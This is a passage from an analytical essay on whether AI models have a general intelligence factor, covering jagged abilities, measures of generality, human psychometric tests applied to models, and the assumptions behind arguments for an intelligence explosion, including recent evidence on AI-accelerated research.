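The ADeLe Team, who are developing an alternative to factor analysis, make a more basic objection. They argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. A model's abilities are jagged if it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

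Suppose people find two tests equally hard, and three models score (90, 30), (60, 20) and (30, 10) on them. The scores correlate perfectly across the models, so a single factor accounts for all the variance, yet every model does three times as well on the first test as on the second. This is possible because a correlation uses only each score's distance from the test's average. It discards the averages themselves, 60 and 20, so it doesn't show that all three models are bad at the second test.

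The ADeLe Team's objection fails by their own account of factor analysis. They point out that an ability that every model in a generation has, or that every model lacks, will not appear as a factor because it doesn't distinguish one model from another. Factor analysis therefore can't detect a weakness common to all models, however severe. The objection does hold for unevenness that differs from model to model. If one model scored (90, 30) and another (30, 90), the general factor would weaken, and "Claudiness" is a mild case of this.

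People noticed jagged abilities in machines long before language models. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we see and move without effort and don't notice how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard, but may need less computation.

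Mental rotation, judging whether two pictures show the same object from different angles, is a current example. *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests* (Lesigang and Pietschnig, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3 with 430 people, each of whom took at least one of five visual tests. On mental rotation, the models mostly ranked between the bottom and the 7th percentile. Those ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat. On one part of the cube test, every person scored at least 18 out of 24, so a model that scored 17 would have come last, even though guessing would give only 12. On pattern-completion puzzles, the models ranked between the bottom and the 79th percentile, depending on the test and the instructions.

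### Measuring generality in one system

A factor describes differences across a population, so judging whether a single model is general requires another kind of measure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average of a model's scores with one that penalises low scores. For example, the ordinary average of 90 and 30 is 60, while the geometric mean, √(90 × 30), is about 52. Penalising low scores assumes that the scores are comparable, but 30% on a very hard test may reflect as much ability as 90% on an easy one.

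Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, deal with this by starting from difficulty. Their idea is that a fully general system solves every kind of task up to some level of difficulty. If ψ(h) is the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves, then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

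generality = 1 / S

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another system solves half the tasks at every level, so it succeeds at some very hard tasks and fails at some trivial ones. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

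Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed on easy ones that followed other patterns. Both were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The researchers also point out that no one can calculate an individual's generality from g. A population with a strong general factor could still include a few extreme specialists.

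How general an AI system appears depends heavily on the difficulty scale. In one experiment on programs that classify flowers, more capable programs tended to be less general on one scale (a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality) and slightly more general on another (0.11). A language model that looks jagged when researchers rank tasks by difficulty for people might look much smoother on a scale based on difficulty for machines.

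ADeLe extends this approach from one scale of difficulty to eighteen, which cover reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge and other demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated the demands of questions from 63 tasks and used the answers of 15 models to build a profile of each model's abilities. They could then predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly by comparing its profile with the question's demands. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from kinds of task left out of the fitting, the method identified which was which 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The profiles reveal weaknesses that all models share, which a factor analysis would miss. However, scores on the eighteen scales could correlate strongly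 across models, so the profiles do not show that models have eighteen independent abilities.

### Giving models human tests

An AI model's verbal and perceptual abilities can differ so much that a single IQ score describes neither. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures. The other five scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning.

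Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then built harder tests of the same kinds for newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one test, models had to find the missing weight on a set of balanced scales, presented in either words or pictures. Models improved much faster on the version with words, although the algebra was the same. The researchers suspect a limit in how the models are built, but admit that a shortage of visual training data could also explain the gap.

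A test also may not measure the same ability in a model as it does in a person. Psychologists establish what a test measures by studying samples of the people it is meant for, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, and that evidence doesn't automatically carry over to AI. For example, repeating a string of digits tests a person's memory because the digits are gone once the examiner has read them out, but a language model still has them in its input and only has to copy them. The words in the new vocabulary test became steadily rarer, which would make it harder for people, but the models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones.

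*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar mismatch with NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from those that psychologists use to study the brain. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. People made mistakes mainly because they forgot earlier moves. When given a record of their moves, they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record but had trouble using it. Several scored close to zero on the harder picture version, and GPT-5's score on one picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words.

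The same researchers also ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten ordinary benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Among the ten models that took NeuroCognition, overall scores correlated at 0.86 with average performance on standard benchmarks. But when Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tests were hard for each model and for their eleven human participants, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For the other eight models, the relation was close to zero or negative, so one of them could match a person's total score while failing different versions of the tests.

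## Judging arguments from general intelligence to an intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

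Good didn't need a g factor, because his definition does the work. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, whether or not the two abilities correlate. But nobody has such a machine to start from. Arguments about real AI begin with systems that do well on many tasks, and they usually need four assumptions to reach an explosion:

1. A single scale of intelligence can rank all minds, including machines.
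2. AI can move far above people on that scale.
3. Systems higher on the scale are better at AI research.
4. Each improvement in AI helps researchers, human or artificial, to find the next one quickly enough that progress doesn't fade.

### Ranking minds on one scale

The best-known formal scale for machines makes no use of correlations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected IQ-style scores because these compare an individual with a group, and the group of existing machines keeps changing. They surveyed psychologists' definitions, including Spearman's g, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem that gives the agent observations and rewards, as long as a computer could simulate it. The score of an agent π is

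Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in an environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it fails in even the simplest environments that aren't chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards does better.

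The formula can score an agent without a population or a positive manifold, but someone has to choose the weights. Each weight depends on the length of a program, which depends on the language it is written in (strictly, on a "reference machine" that runs it). Suppose there are only two environments, with lengths of 3 and 6 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/64. Agent A collects 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B does the reverse. A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.04. In a language where the two lengths are swapped, their scores are swapped too.

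Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. But eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that simple environments also dominate the measure. Those with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

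Scores on this scale also can't exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Intelligence measured this way therefore can't keep growing exponentially, even if its practical effects could.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence differently in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two programs play chess equally well, the one that learned from a thousand games is more intelligent than the one that needed a million. By this definition, training a model on more data can make it far more skilled without making it any more intelligent, so AI capabilities could explode without an explosion in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

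Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they see no neutral way to list and weight all the goals and environments. If one method gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible method will give a very different figure. They also point out that if intelligence has no linear order, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. Even a linear order wouldn't be enough, because it only ranks systems. Exponential growth also needs a unit and a zero, and IQ has neither.

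A strong general factor does weaken their objection when the comparison is between similar AI models. Suppose two researchers each build a scale from six tests, with no test in common. If every pair of the twelve tests correlates at 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, the two scales will correlate at (6 × 0.73) / (1 + 5 × 0.73), or 0.94, and will rank the models almost identically. If the tests correlated at only 0.1, the scales would correlate at 0.4. But this agreement holds only for the kinds of model and test in the sample, so it doesn't extend to comparing a model with a person. A jagged model can be far ahead of a person on one reasonable set of tests and far behind on another.

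The writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel. According to The New Atlantis, he thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. That doesn't follow, because the machine Good described would beat every person at every task, so it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted.

An explosion wouldn't have to start with such a machine either, because a system that was superhuman at AI research and poor at everything else could start one, as long as its successors were even better at research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means finding good solutions to many kinds of problem without using much computation. But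 he thinks the definition matters little here, because a machine that could transform the world would do so whatever people called it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a good reason not to plot an explosion as a rising curve of "intelligence", but a weaker reason to think that one can't happen.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky makes his best-known claim about how far AI could rise above people with a diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He draws the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. Below it he draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and the last two close together. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

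Yudkowsky's claim is about brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he suggests that they differ by a few genetic "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. He adds that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that people can barely multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He infers that much better designs are possible.

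The essay never mentions g, and g couldn't support its argument. A human g factor describes differences among people, who all lie on the short stretch between the village idiot and Einstein. *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for general factors in other animals. But a factor derived from mice's scores only compares mice with other mice. The average mouse scores zero on it, just as the average person scores zero on human g. Ranking species would require a separate analysis of the differences between them.

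The gap between chimpanzees and people is better evidence, because a fairly small biological change seems to have led to cities and science. But much of that gap may come from culture. When psychologists compare young children with chimpanzees and bonobos, the children stand out mainly in copying others and understanding their intentions. A species that copies well can accumulate knowledge over thousands of generations, so people today start with ideas that none of them could have invented alone. If culture does explain much of the gap, then the gap exaggerates what a better brain achieves by itself. AI also couldn't repeat the leap in the same way, because language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing. Copies of a model might still pool new discoveries faster than people can.

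Many readers, and at times Yudkowsky, also took the diagram as a forecast that AI would pass through the human range very quickly. The history of chess counts against that forecast. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, found that chess programs took decades to go from human beginner level to beating the best players. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper suggests a reason: giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power seems to raise its rating only linearly, so even very rapid growth in computing power produces steady progress. However, chess is only one skill, and the time engineers take to improve chess programs doesn't measure how different two brains are.

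In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded on X that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that he meant the time AI takes to get from apparently village-idiot level to apparently Einstein level, and that he had not changed his mind about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's. He said in his defence that this progress had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also argued that models may not have reached the village idiot's level until OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

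Five years is short by the standards of the field but much longer than the "weeks or hours" in which Yudkowsky once expected an AI to surpass everyone. That forecast concerned an AI more advanced than current ones, so slow progress so far doesn't refute it. The dates are also hard to determine, because models with uneven abilities pass the village idiot at different times on different tasks.

### Deep insights or shared tools

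The "weeks or hours" forecast comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which they disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into general methods of thinking could carry one system far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought that mental power consists mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which accumulate gradually and which rival groups borrow or buy from one another. If so, no single project would get far ahead.

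This resembles the old argument between Spearman and Thomson, and a general factor can't settle it either. Scores on different benchmarks would rise together whether one insight improved a model at everything or every leading company adopted the same growing stock of tools. Similarly, they would rise together in both Epoch AI's "deep" world and its "contingent" one.

Hanson predicted that once machines could do human work, the world economy would double in a month to a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether one system would pull ahead than about whether AI would bring very fast change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought no single AI could contribute more than a tiny share of progress in an economy of seven billion people, though Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had not confirmed this summary.

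### Whether better models are better researchers

A general factor is most useful for linking general ability to skill at AI research. In Zhu's data, a model's average score on other benchmarks predicted its performance on work-related ones well. If AI research is like the work in those benchmarks, models with higher general scores will usually be better at it.

Newer models seem to help researchers more. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and success was easy to measure.

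Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match a training technique from a recent human paper. The technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Among the models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5, the model that had helped METR's participants so much, achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique. The test was demanding, because it compared the models with a published success, and most researchers' attempts presumably fail. Even so, at 2%, Fable 5 was a long way from doing the research unaided.

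*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also identifies creativity and judgement as the main weaknesses. General scores can hide such weaknesses. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A factor analysis also would not reveal a lack of research judgement that all current models share.

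### Whether the gains keep coming

Even if AI becomes good at AI research, an explosion still depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. The key assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", is that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear reactor, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

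In a simplified version for AI, the first improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds k times as much as the one before. If k is below 1, the total gain, 10 + 10k + 10k² + ..., approaches 10 / (1 − k). That is 20 units when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1, every improvement adds another 10 units, and if k is above 1, each improvement adds more than the last.

The time between steps also matters. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because a few neutrons came late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve its own software would go through the loop much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

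Yudkowsky sets out the case for a "fizzle" as well as an explosion. In many problems the number of possible solutions grows exponentially, so w units of work may improve performance only by log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units and recalculating raises the result to only 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it.

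Against this, he points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and the returns to natural selection may be a poor guide to the returns to engineering. His stronger argument is that people have never been able to use the gains from science to build themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that companies such as Google and Intel also improve themselves, yet their percentage growth slows as they get larger. The same argument would answer Naam, because those companies still depended on ordinary human brains.

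A g factor doesn't help here, because correlations between abilities don't measure how hard the next improvement will be to find. Evidence from AI companies is more relevant. After eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase in pace to AI.

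The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The estimate also depends on treating equal steps on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal amounts of progress. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

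Even a true doubling could be a one-off gain from better tools. An explosion would require the faster research to produce models that speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Shortages of computing power or real-world experimental data could prevent that, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.
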